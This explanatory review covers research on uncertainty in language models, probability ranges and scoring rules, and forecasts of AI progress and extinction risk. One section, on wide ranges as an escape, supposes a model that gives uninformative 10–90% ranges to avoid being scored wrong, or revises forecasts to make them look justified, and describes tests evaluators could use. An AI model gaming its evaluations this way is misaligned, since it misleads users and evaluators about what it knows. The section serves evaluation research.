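In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used larger language models as better-informed forecasters of the next token in a text. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, whereas "Vänern is" has many, but a small model may be uncertain about both. The researchers labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if a larger model was nearly certain of the next token, and "aleatoric-like" if the larger model was about equally uncertain.

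They then trained a simple probe to predict this label from the small model's internal activations, without access to the larger model. They used LLaMA models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters and selected tokens on which the small model was similarly uncertain. Given one token of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly 94% of the time on new Wikipedia articles. Ranking them by the small model's entropy was correct only 54% of the time. A probe trained on Wikipedia was still correct 82% of the time on computer code. The test left out borderline tokens, however. When the researchers included them in a similar test with a larger model of 65 billion parameters, the share of tokens classified correctly fell from about 85% to about 75%.

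They also tried a method that needs no larger model. They showed the small model a copy of the prompt already completed with one of its own guesses and checked whether it repeated the guess. As with cheating on pairs, a model that lacks the fact should be easier to influence. The method ranked tokens correctly about 70% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but it failed for the Pythia family of models.

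These results suggest that models have some internal information about whether a text has one likely continuation or several. But the larger model is only a proxy for the truth, and the method treats all of that model's uncertainty as aleatoric. Even the best model may be uncertain whether a war will happen, and a probe of this kind would then classify the outcome as unknowable, although a defence minister may already know it.

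### Questions with several valid answers

Most tests of uncertainty in language models use questions with one correct answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) built two sets of questions with several valid answers in *The Illusion of Certainty*. One question asks for an essential component of the "fire triangle", for which heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. They estimated how probable each answer should be by counting how often the relevant fact appears in English Wikipedia, which gave 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. They defined a model's epistemic uncertainty as the distance between the probabilities it assigns to the answers and these estimates.

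The tests used versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often each method correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly.

| Method | One valid answer (TriviaQA) | Several valid answers (MAQA*) | Several valid answers (AmbigQA*) |
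|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probes of internal activations | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

A model that spreads its probability over three answers lacks knowledge if only one is valid, but may be exactly right if all three are. Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation based only on a model's answer probabilities can separate these cases. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can't reliably separate them either. If one model always answers "heat", another "fuel" and another "oxygen", they disagree as much as possible, yet their average prediction is close to the Wikipedia figures.

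The proof applies to models of any size. The poor results for probes are only experimental, so probes might do better on the much stronger models of late 2026. The Wikipedia standard is also questionable, because a model that has learned all three components but always answers "oxygen" would count as highly uncertain. Tomov and colleagues suggest building uncertainty into training and cite pair prediction as one way to do it.

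Forecasting questions resemble questions with several valid answers because more than one outcome may really be possible. A method that works well on trivia may therefore fail to show whether a model's 50% forecast for a merger comes from ignorance or from chance.

### Conflicting definitions

Some researchers doubt that the two kinds of uncertainty are distinct. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* gives an example that amounts to a coin with either two heads or two tails. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, it is as high as possible, because one gives heads a probability of 100% and the other 0%. If it means the number of remaining hypotheses, it is close to its minimum, because there are only two. A coin whose bias could be anything has more epistemic uncertainty by the second definition, because it leaves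 far more hypotheses, but less by the first, because the variance of the probability of heads is only 0.08, compared with 0.25 for the coin with two identical sides.

Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict too. Suppose a developer fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. More data will never remove the resulting error, so some researchers call it aleatoric. Others call it epistemic because a more flexible model would remove it.

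The post also cites tests of twelve methods in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Inputs that scored high on one nearly always scored high on the other, so the methods barely distinguished the two.

The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is even less clear for chatbots because they can ask questions. If a user describes a rash in one sentence, the chatbot may be unable to do better than 50% at judging whether it is an allergy. The uncertainty is irreducible given that sentence, but one follow-up question might remove most of it. The engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen concluded that the choice of label depends on which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. The same applies to the X-ray example, where doctors who are split on a scan might all agree after seeing a better image of the same bone.

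ICLR Blogposts would keep both words for rough communication but asks researchers to specify the task and the source of the uncertainty. The measurements with repeated labels specify both, and their results don't depend on what the two parts of the uncertainty are called. Once an evaluator has fixed the scans, the doctors and the model's groups, the 32% disagreement rate can be observed. A better reader of the same scans could remove 0.09 of the total 0.25, but removing any of the other 0.16 would take new information about the patients.

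Even a perfect split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would not show whether a probability comes from counts or judgment. When a flipped coin is hidden under someone's hand, all of the uncertainty is epistemic, but the 50% still comes from counts. For a possible war, a model's forecast would help the user more if it included the information that could change it, such as an order to mobilize troops, than if it labeled the uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic. If the order comes, an evaluator can check whether the forecast changes.

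## Probability ranges: asking for them and rewarding them

A model can show how settled its probability is by giving a lower and an upper probability instead of one number. For a fair coin, both should be 50%. For a merger that a regulator has yet to rule on, a cautious model might answer "between 10% and 90%". Both answers centre on 50%, but the wide range in the second shows that the evidence doesn't support any particular figure.

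The width of a range depends on how much evidence there is, whether that evidence consists of counts or judgment. None of the seven light-rail schemes that planners compared with the Edinburgh tram had a large overrun, but with so few cases, the true rate of large overruns could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to about 30%. A model that gives a range should therefore also state what the probability is based on.

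### Betting prices and ranges

Suppose a user asks which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup. England and Wales co-hosted it, so a well-informed model might give each a 50% probability. A model that knows nothing about cricket might do the same. *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) used two prompts to tell these situations apart.

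The first prompt uses de Finetti's betting definition of probability. It asks the model for the most it would pay for a ticket on each possible answer that pays $1 if that answer is correct, and the prices must add up to $1. The prompt also tells the model to consider different readings of the question and the possibility that several answers are correct. Yang and colleagues measure first-order uncertainty by the entropy of the prices, which is highest when the prices are equal.

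The second prompt instructs the model to give a probability range for each answer, from the lowest value it judges plausible to the highest it judges defensible.

A program checks the replies and repeats the request if the numbers are inconsistent. The lower probabilities must add up to no more than 100%, and the upper probabilities to at least 100%. If a model gave a merger at least a 60% chance of going through and at least a 50% chance of failing, no single probability could fit both. In practice, the program checks only the lower probabilities, because the uncertainty score for a whole question uses only those.

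For a single answer, second-order uncertainty is the width of the range, the upper probability minus the lower one. For a whole question, Yang and colleagues use

1 − (sum of the lower probabilities).

The coin scores 1 − (0.5 + 0.5) = 0. If the model gives a range of 10–90% both to the merger going through and to it failing, the merger scores 1 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8, the width of either range. With more than two answers, this formula gives an upper limit on a more exact measure that takes much longer to compute.

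The check can't detect a lazy reply. A model that gave every answer a range of 0–100% would pass it every time.

### Letter puzzles with controlled noise

Nobody knows how uncertain a model ought to be about its own probabilities on ordinary questions, so Yang and colleagues made puzzles that let them control both orders of uncertainty. GPT-5 mini saw pairs of letter strings and had to infer the rule connecting them. The rule moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then moved the last letter to the front, so APPLE became RNCCY. Each output letter also had a fixed chance of appearing in lower case. Even if the model knew the rule, it couldn't predict which letters would be lower case, and the researchers accepted any mix of upper and lower case as correct.

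In the first test, the prompt always contained 80 examples, while the chance of a lower-case output rose from 0% to 50%. The entropy of the betting prices and the uncertainty implied by the model's ordinary stated confidence both rose roughly in proportion, but the width of its probability ranges hardly changed. More randomness in the outputs therefore raised first-order uncertainty but barely changed second-order uncertainty.

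In the second test, the chance of lower case stayed at 25% while the number of examples varied, up to a maximum of 80. With more examples, the model made fewer errors and gave correspondingly narrower ranges. Its ordinary stated confidence stayed too low and did not reflect the improvement.

However, a model may give narrower ranges after seeing more examples only because the prompt is longer. Researchers could test this by adding examples of an unrelated rule. If the ranges narrowed just as much, their width would depend on the amount of text rather than on relevant evidence.

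### Results on ordinary questions

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 questions from each of several datasets. Two of the datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA, mix questions with one valid answer and questions with several. The entropy of the betting prices identified the ambiguous questions better than the other methods, including semantic entropy. Asking the models for the probability that a question was ambiguous worked less well on MAQA.

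The next table covers questions with one valid answer. It shows how often each measure scored a wrong answer as more uncertain than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Measure | GPT-5: MMLU-Pro | GPT-5: MAQA | GPT-5: AmbigQA | Gemini: MMLU-Pro | Gemini: MAQA | Gemini: AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stated confidence | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
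| Width of the stated range | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Spread of five repeated estimates | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The stated range was hardly better than ordinary confidence for GPT-5, but it improved the ranking by four to five percentage points for Gemini. Ranges therefore help modestly in detecting errors, though that is not their main purpose.

The widths of the ranges also correlated well with the distance between a model's answer probabilities and the Wikipedia-based estimates of Tomov and colleagues. This is consistent with their proof that answer probabilities can't reveal epistemic uncertainty, because a range contains information that those probabilities lack. When a model had to choose one answer, it usually picked the answer whose range had the highest lower end.

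All these questions had known answers, so the experiments do not show whether a model's range for a merger or a war would be equally meaningful.

### Ranges from five adapters

A developer can also get ranges by training several versions of a model and measuring how much they disagree. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) did this with adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. For most datasets, they trained five adapters per model, varying the adapters' size, learning rate and sample of training data, as well as the parts of the model they changed. An answer's range runs from the lowest to the highest probability that the adapters give it.

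The system gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative. If "yes" has a range of 55–80% and "no" has 20–45%, it answers "yes". If the ranges are 45–70% and 30–55%, it returns both answers. It would also return both for a fair coin and for a merger at 10–90%, so a user would need to see the ranges to tell those cases apart.

The tests used versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice science questions, the models committed to an answer 73–91% of the time, and 89–98% of those answers were correct. When the researchers corrupted the supporting fact in the prompt, the commitment rate fell from 87–92% to 65–71%. The effect was larger for open-ended questions about a passage, where replacing the passage with a wrong one reduced the rate from 31–48% to 4–8%. This drop was appropriate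 because the prompt no longer contained the evidence.

Manchingal and colleagues grouped multiple-choice answers by confidence and checked whether each group's range contained the share of correct answers. It did in 24 of 30 groups. Most of the misses were in the most confident groups, where the ranges were too narrow. This check alone is easy to pass, because ranges of 0–100% would have contained the share in all 30 groups.

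Much of the benefit came from having five adapters rather than from keeping their probabilities as a range. When the Gemma system answered only the 80% of passage questions with the lowest uncertainty, its accuracy was 85.0%. Averaging the same five adapters and ranking the questions by entropy gave 84.5%. The range was more useful for detecting wrong passages on Gemma, but the averaged adapters did better on Qwen.

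A wide range can have a trivial cause. In one example, the correct answer was "special holiday meals", and the five adapters gave probabilities from 3% to 94% for starting the answer with "special" in lower case. They mostly disagreed about whether to capitalize the word. After the system grouped answers by meaning, every adapter gave at least 78% to the correct group. Developers therefore need to check that all the probabilities refer to the same event before treating disagreement as uncertainty about that event.

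Adding adapters can widen a range but never narrow it, so widths are comparable only between systems with the same number of adapters. The five adapters also share one original model and can all repeat its mistakes, just as the eight networks in the picture-labelling test were all confidently wrong.

### A Beta distribution for each forecast

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, to read a question and another model's forecast and return a distribution over the event's probability. The calibrator uses the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. The distribution's mean, α/(α + β), serves as the calibrator's forecast, and the distribution narrows as α and β grow.

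Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are 20 and about 7 percentage points, so the first represents much more second-order uncertainty. Both give the event a 60% chance, so a scoring rule that uses only that chance and the outcome scores them the same. The calibrator can learn the mean from outcomes but gets no direct information from them about the width.

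Dai and colleagues confirmed this with 30,000 artificial questions of three types. Each question had one outcome. In one version of the training, the calibrator also saw 1,000 simulated human forecasts per question.

| True distribution | Learned from outcomes alone | Learned from outcomes and simulated forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(50, 10) | Beta(1.4, 0.4) | Beta(44.8, 9.1) |
| Beta(5, 5) | Beta(0.6, 0.8) | Beta(4.5, 5.0) |
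| Beta(10, 50) | Beta(0.2, 1.2) | Beta(6.7, 33.5) |

Training on outcomes alone gave roughly correct means but distributions that were far too wide. The simulated forecasts fixed most of this, although they came from the true distributions, which real forecasters don't know.

For real questions, the calibrator learned the width from people. Metaculus supplied the distribution of individual forecasts. Polymarket has only a price, so Dai and colleagues used the spread of its past prices. The Metaculus distribution shows how much forecasters disagree, and they may agree because they have read the same news, whereas the spread of Polymarket's prices shows how far opinion moved over time.

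The test used 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. These are the results for forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4:

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| As the model stated it | 0.146 | 0.104 |
| After a standard rescaling of the probabilities | 0.129 | 0.034 |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes | 0.128 | 0.036 |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.027 |
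| Average human forecast | 0.061 | 0.055 |

Simple rescaling could also have produced most of the improvement in the Brier score. The answer to 83% of the questions was "no", so a constant forecast of 17% would have scored 0.141, better than Claude's original forecasts. On 3,208 questions from another platform, Kalshi, the calibrator improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.238 to 0.228, while standard rescaling made it worse.

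Dai and colleagues checked the width against forecasting error. When they ranked forecasts by the variance of their distributions, the wider ones had worse Brier scores, and the pattern was much clearer than for the models' stated confidence. However, this could happen even if the width contained no information of its own. The variance of a Beta distribution with mean m is

m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1),

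which is largest for means near 50% if α + β stays the same. Calibrated forecasts near 50% also have the worst expected Brier scores, however well founded they are. A fairer check would compare wide and narrow distributions with the same mean. But if both sets of forecasts were calibrated, their average scores would be equal, so even this check could only expose errors in the mean.

Each approach therefore tests a different meaning of width:

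| Approach | Source of the width | What researchers checked it against |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted range | The model's own lower and upper probabilities | Noise and number of examples in puzzles, and wrong answers |
| Credal language model | Disagreement among five adapters | Share of correct answers, and corrupted evidence |
| Beta calibrator | Disagreement among people, or changes in market prices | Forecasting error, and the spread of human forecasts |

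### Why no ordinary score rewards an honest range

RLCR and similar methods score a single stated probability. To reward a range, a developer would need a scoring rule under which a forecaster who believes "60–80%" does best by reporting exactly that range. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that no such rule exists if the score depends only on the report and the outcome.

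They call a rule for ranges proper if an honest report has an expected score at least as good as any other report's, whichever probability in the forecaster's range is correct. The rule must also work for forecasters who believe a single number. The Brier penalty shows why these two requirements conflict. The first three rows of the table give the expected penalty for reporting one number, and the last row gives the highest penalty the rule could give an honest report of 60–80%.

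| Report | If the true probability is 60% | If it is 70% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 60–80% | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

If the true probability is 60%, the range 60–80% must do at least as well as the report "60%", so its expected penalty can't exceed 0.24. If the true probability is 80%, the limit is 0.16. The expected penalty for any fixed report changes linearly with the true probability, so at 70% the range's expected penalty can be at most 0.20. But a forecaster who believes the probability is exactly 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so, and would do better by falsely reporting 60–80%.

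Any rule that rewards precise forecasters for honesty has this problem, because the lowest achievable penalty follows a curve and a range's penalty follows a straight line. Singh and colleagues show that the conflict disappears only if the curve is made completely straight. Every report then gets the same score for a given outcome, so the forecaster has no incentive to report honestly.

Singh and colleagues describe several earlier results of this kind. Seidenfeld and others (2012) showed that a scoring rule for ranges must either weaken the incentive for honesty or let some ranges score worse than more precise forecasts. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2015) warned that such compromises can reward false precision, and Schoenfield (2017) also found that continuous scoring rules for ranges fail. Konek argues that the impossibility comes from the nature of imprecise beliefs rather than a defect in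 the scoring rules.

### Randomizing how the range becomes a choice

The impossibility arises because a forecaster who believes a probability is between 60% and 80% cannot choose between reports that score better under different probabilities in that range. Singh and colleagues add a decision-maker, who tells the forecaster how they will turn a range into a choice and rewards the forecaster according to how well that choice turns out.

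If the decision-maker announces one fixed method for acting on a range, different ranges can earn the same payment. For example, if the decision-maker always acts on the midpoint, "70%" and "60–80%" lead to the same action and the same payment. Judging by the worst case has the same problem. Choosing the method at random after the forecaster has reported solves this. The forecaster knows how likely each method is, but not which one the decision-maker will use.

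For a yes-or-no event, the procedure could work as follows:

1. The forecaster reports a lower and an upper probability.
2. A program draws a number w between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
3. The decision-maker acts on the probability lower + w × (upper − lower).
4. The forecaster receives the Brier penalty for that probability.

A forecaster who believes 60–80% applies the same w to its own belief. If w is 0.25, it calculates its expected penalty as if the event had a 65% chance. Reporting 60–80% then produces the best possible probability for every w, with an average expected penalty of 0.207. Reporting 70% raises the penalty to 0.210, and reporting 0–100% raises it to 0.300. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with a belief of 40–60%, where no other report did as well as the honest range.

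The proof requires that every possible weighting of the range has some chance of being drawn and that every probability has a different best action. A company that only has to decide whether to open an office may make the same choice at 3% as at 5%, so its payment would give the forecaster no reason to distinguish them. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because the action is the probability itself.

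The most troublesome assumption for language models is that the forecaster uses the randomly drawn w to judge its own prospects. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a model according to its average reward on actual outcomes, which w does not affect. Suppose that 70% of a certain kind of event happen. Always reporting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.210, while reporting 60–80% gives 0.213, because the program sometimes scores a number like 62% or 79% instead of 70%. Ordinary training on this reward would therefore shrink the range to a single number.

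Singh and colleagues leave applications in machine learning to future work. For now, a developer who wants to train a model to give probability ranges needs a target for their width, which single outcomes don't provide. The target could come from human forecasts, as in the Beta calibrator, or from repeated outcomes, where the developer can check for higher-order calibration.

### When a wide range is an escape

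A model that has learned to avoid being wrong might answer "10–90%" to every difficult question. If it gave that range for 100 mergers, the results would clearly contradict it only if almost none or almost all of them went through. Evaluators can remove much of the incentive to give wide ranges by also requiring a single best estimate and scoring it as usual, since the width of the range doesn't affect that score.

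Evaluators still need to find out whether the width of a range is informative. For some questions, the correct range is known. If an urn of 100 balls contains at least 30 and at most 70 red ones, and nothing else is known, the range for the probability of drawing a red ball should be 30–70%. With a bent coin, evaluators can control how much evidence the model sees. The ranges below assume that every bias was equally likely at first and extend two standard deviations to either side of the estimate.

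| What the model knows | Reasonable range for heads |
|---|---|
| The coin is bent, and nobody has tossed it | Close to 0–100% |
| It landed heads in 5 of 10 tosses | 22–78% |
| It landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses | 40–60% |
| The same 100 tosses, plus 1,000 tosses of an unrelated coin | 40–60% |

A model does not have to reproduce these figures exactly, since a range can cover more or less of what is plausible. But its range should narrow from the first row to the third and stay the same in the fourth. A model that always gives wide ranges to avoid committing itself would fail to narrow them across the first three rows, and one that responds only to the length of the prompt would change its range in the fourth. Yang and colleagues' puzzles resemble the first three rows. The corrupted passages in the adapter experiments test the reverse case, in which relevant evidence disappears.

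For real events, evaluators could collect forecasts with the same midpoint but different widths, such as 45–55% and 10–90%, and record how far later forecasts move when relevant news arrives. If later forecasts move no further after wide ranges than after narrow ones, the widths gave users no information about how settled the probabilities were. The later forecasts should come from a market or another forecaster, because a model could otherwise make its wide ranges look justified by revising its forecasts often. The Beta calibrator in its current form would have trouble with this test because it doesn't take news as input.

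A model can reasonably widen its range after news, for example when one report that a regulator will approve a merger is followed by an equally reliable report that it won't. Evaluators would therefore need independent raters to judge, before seeing the model's new range, whether each piece of news reduces or increases the uncertainty. They could run this test on mergers within months, but for a forecast about the next several decades, relevant news may be scarce and the raters may disagree about what it means.

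## Events without precedent: forecasts of AI progress and human extinction

Humans have never gone extinct, so forecasters have no past frequency to work from. They can look at other species, nuclear near misses or how earlier technologies turned out, but none of these is closely comparable. Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, because some of them cover only the next year or two. Forecasters still have to rely mostly on judgment for both subjects.

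### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 and to debate their estimates. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the results with the institute.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month tournament with four stages. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, the institute also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

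The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it describe the results. The table gives median forecasts. "Catastrophe" means the death of at least 10% of all people within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
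| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war when measured in percentage points. But the experts' extinction forecast was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war, so the two gaps are almost equal as ratios.

Both groups have weaknesses as forecasters of events up to 2100. Superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within about two years. The experts volunteered for a long tournament about the end of the world, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on extinction risks. People who were already worried may therefore have been more likely to sign up as experts and to stay.

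Participants who gave high probabilities for AI risks also tended to give high ones for nuclear and biological risks. Each forecast may therefore partly reflect a general sense of how fragile humanity is, rather than evidence about that particular danger.

### Why debate changed few minds

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active ones, although the institute paid them to persuade others. Several later gave practical reasons. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. Others mentioned hasty notes, anonymous teammates and the difficulty of settling complex questions in comment threads.

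A better format might have produced more agreement, but the participants most and least worried about AI already agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-term questions and still gave very different probabilities of extinction. One reader of the results thought the two groups disagreed mainly about whether to take the inside view or the outside view of AI. Someone taking the outside view might point out that people have survived every earlier technology, while someone taking the inside view might argue that systems more capable than humans would be unusually hard to control.

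The format of the question can matter more than any argument. In a parallel survey of the public, people gave extinction probabilities about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. A drop that large would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who have more practice with such numbers. Another commenter replied that even a thousandfold drop would fit that expectation. It would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI into about 1 in 260,000.

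The tournament's confidence intervals don't capture this kind of uncertainty. The upper end of the 95% interval for the superforecasters' total extinction risk was about twice the lower end, but the interval describes how precisely the institute measured the group's median. A language model that quoted it as the range of plausible risks would greatly overstate how much anyone knows about the risk.

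### What survival until 2100 would show

People can calculate Brier scores for forecasts of human extinction by 2100 only if humans survive. In that case, a forecast of 0.38% will have a score of about 0.00001, a forecast of 3% will have 0.0009, and a forecast of 0% will have a perfect score of 0.

Human survival would provide little evidence for choosing between the two groups. The superforecasters' AI forecast implies a 99.62% chance of survival and the experts' implies 97%, so observing survival would shift the odds in the superforecasters' favour by a factor of only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. Survival would be much stronger evidence against someone who had put the probability of extinction at 90%.

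The institute therefore plans to check whether people who forecast well for 2024 also forecast well for 2030 and 2050. If they do, that would be some reason to trust their forecasts for 2100. But the two camps on AI risk agreed about much of the near future, so their scores may not differ enough to settle the dispute.

### Forecasts of AI progress that came due

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimated that what the leaders predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

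FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The 80% time horizon, from the evaluator METR, is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
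| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average of each group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
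| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | More than 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast was the worst miss. In December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to take about three decades to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, less than two years later. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

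*AI 2027*, an unusually aggressive scenario, still underestimated AI revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall, though, events moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

These misses are correlated. If AI improves faster than expected, mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue will probably all exceed their forecasts, so the six misses in the table may reflect one large surprise.

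Other reviews found smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey that asked people to forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Although the 2025 forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact, other forecasters badly underestimated the 2026 score.

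### Whether past rates explain the misses

Relying on past rates explains part of the error. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would continue at the faster pace seen since 2024 or return to its earlier pace, so many of his forecasts lay halfway between the two. Progress continued at the faster pace. Both trends came from data, and the forecaster had to choose which period to count, as with the two reference classes for the Edinburgh tram.

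A forecast halfway between two trends can be reasonable and still almost certain to be wrong. Suppose a score will reach 30% if progress slows and 90% if it doesn't, and a forecaster thinks both equally likely. The average is 60%, which neither trend would produce. A model's answer would be more informative if it gave both figures and the chance of each.

Todd also misjudged the shape of the trend. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 10% after another 18 months, while doubling every six months gives 32%. Doubling can't continue past 100%, but it was closer to what happened at low scores.

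Another cause of the mathematics forecasts was that Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Past scores could not have shown how large that gap was, because AI had not yet crossed it.

Forecasters have underestimated some measures of AI progress and overestimated others. Language models in 2022 and 2023 exceeded the expectations of superforecasters and most machine-learning researchers, according to an essay Kelsey Piper co-wrote. But a 2023 analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. A model that raised all its AI forecasts would repeat those overestimates.

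These results are a reason to give superforecasters' judgments about AI somewhat less weight. They don't show that 0.38% is too low a probability for extinction, because faster progress could also bring better defences, and the tournament's participants disagreed mainly about the consequences of powerful AI.

### The case for numbers and the case against

People who favour giving numbers for unprecedented events argue that words hide disagreements. For example, the superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens, at 0.074% against 0.01%. The philosopher Toby Ord reversed the order, putting the existential risk over the next century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Ord's figures include permanent disasters short of extinction, but that alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. If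 the superforecasters and Ord had called both risks "small but serious", a donor deciding which risk to help reduce would not have known that they disagreed about which was larger.

Numbers also show how strongly someone is reacting to news. By Bayes' rule, someone who moves from 1% to 2% is treating the news as about twice as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it is not. Other people can then ask whether the news was that informative. Numbers make forecasters accountable as well. Todd could identify his mistakes because he had written down 32% and 7% rather than only "rapid progress".

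The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that economists can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) quote Friedman in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* as an opponent of their view, which is closer to that of the economists John Kay and Mervyn King.

Kay and King follow Keynes in holding that nobody knows enough to give such numbers. They argue that nobody could discuss the probability of inventing the wheel before it was invented, and that afterwards no uncertainty remained. In their words, "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." A precise number can also do harm by making people feel safe. Lehman and colleagues give the example of the 2007 mortgage crisis, caused partly by models that assumed defaults on risky loans could not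 become highly correlated.

The wheel example is strongest for outcomes that nobody can describe. People can describe human extinction, even if they can't foresee how it would happen. Someone who had never imagined a wheel could still have bet that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads. But that bettor would have had no record to rely on, so Kay and King's objection still applies to any claim that the probability was precise.

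The answer may also be knowable even though nobody knows it now. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* suggests that a one-off question about AI and the economy may involve almost no aleatoric uncertainty, because a forecaster who understood both subjects perfectly could work out nearly everything. If so, a wide range of estimates reflects how little people understand now, and research could narrow it.

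### Ngo's proposal for people with different norms

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks that many arguments about AI risk go wrong because people follow different norms for stating probabilities. People following what he calls inside view norms report the probability that their own detailed picture of the future implies. People following Knightian norms also allow for the possibility that they are using the wrong concepts or asking the wrong questions. Two people who find the same arguments convincing could therefore say 90% and 10%, and spend the conversation arguing about whether anyone can be so confident.

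Ngo therefore advises speakers to make claims that people with either norm can discuss. A speaker could say that they have thought about the future of AI a lot and see very few plausible ways for humanity to survive, instead of announcing a 90% chance of catastrophe. The listener can ask about those ways without first agreeing on the probability they justify. Ngo accepts that the difference in norms sometimes affects what people should do, since someone who expects to be surprised would prepare more for the unexpected.

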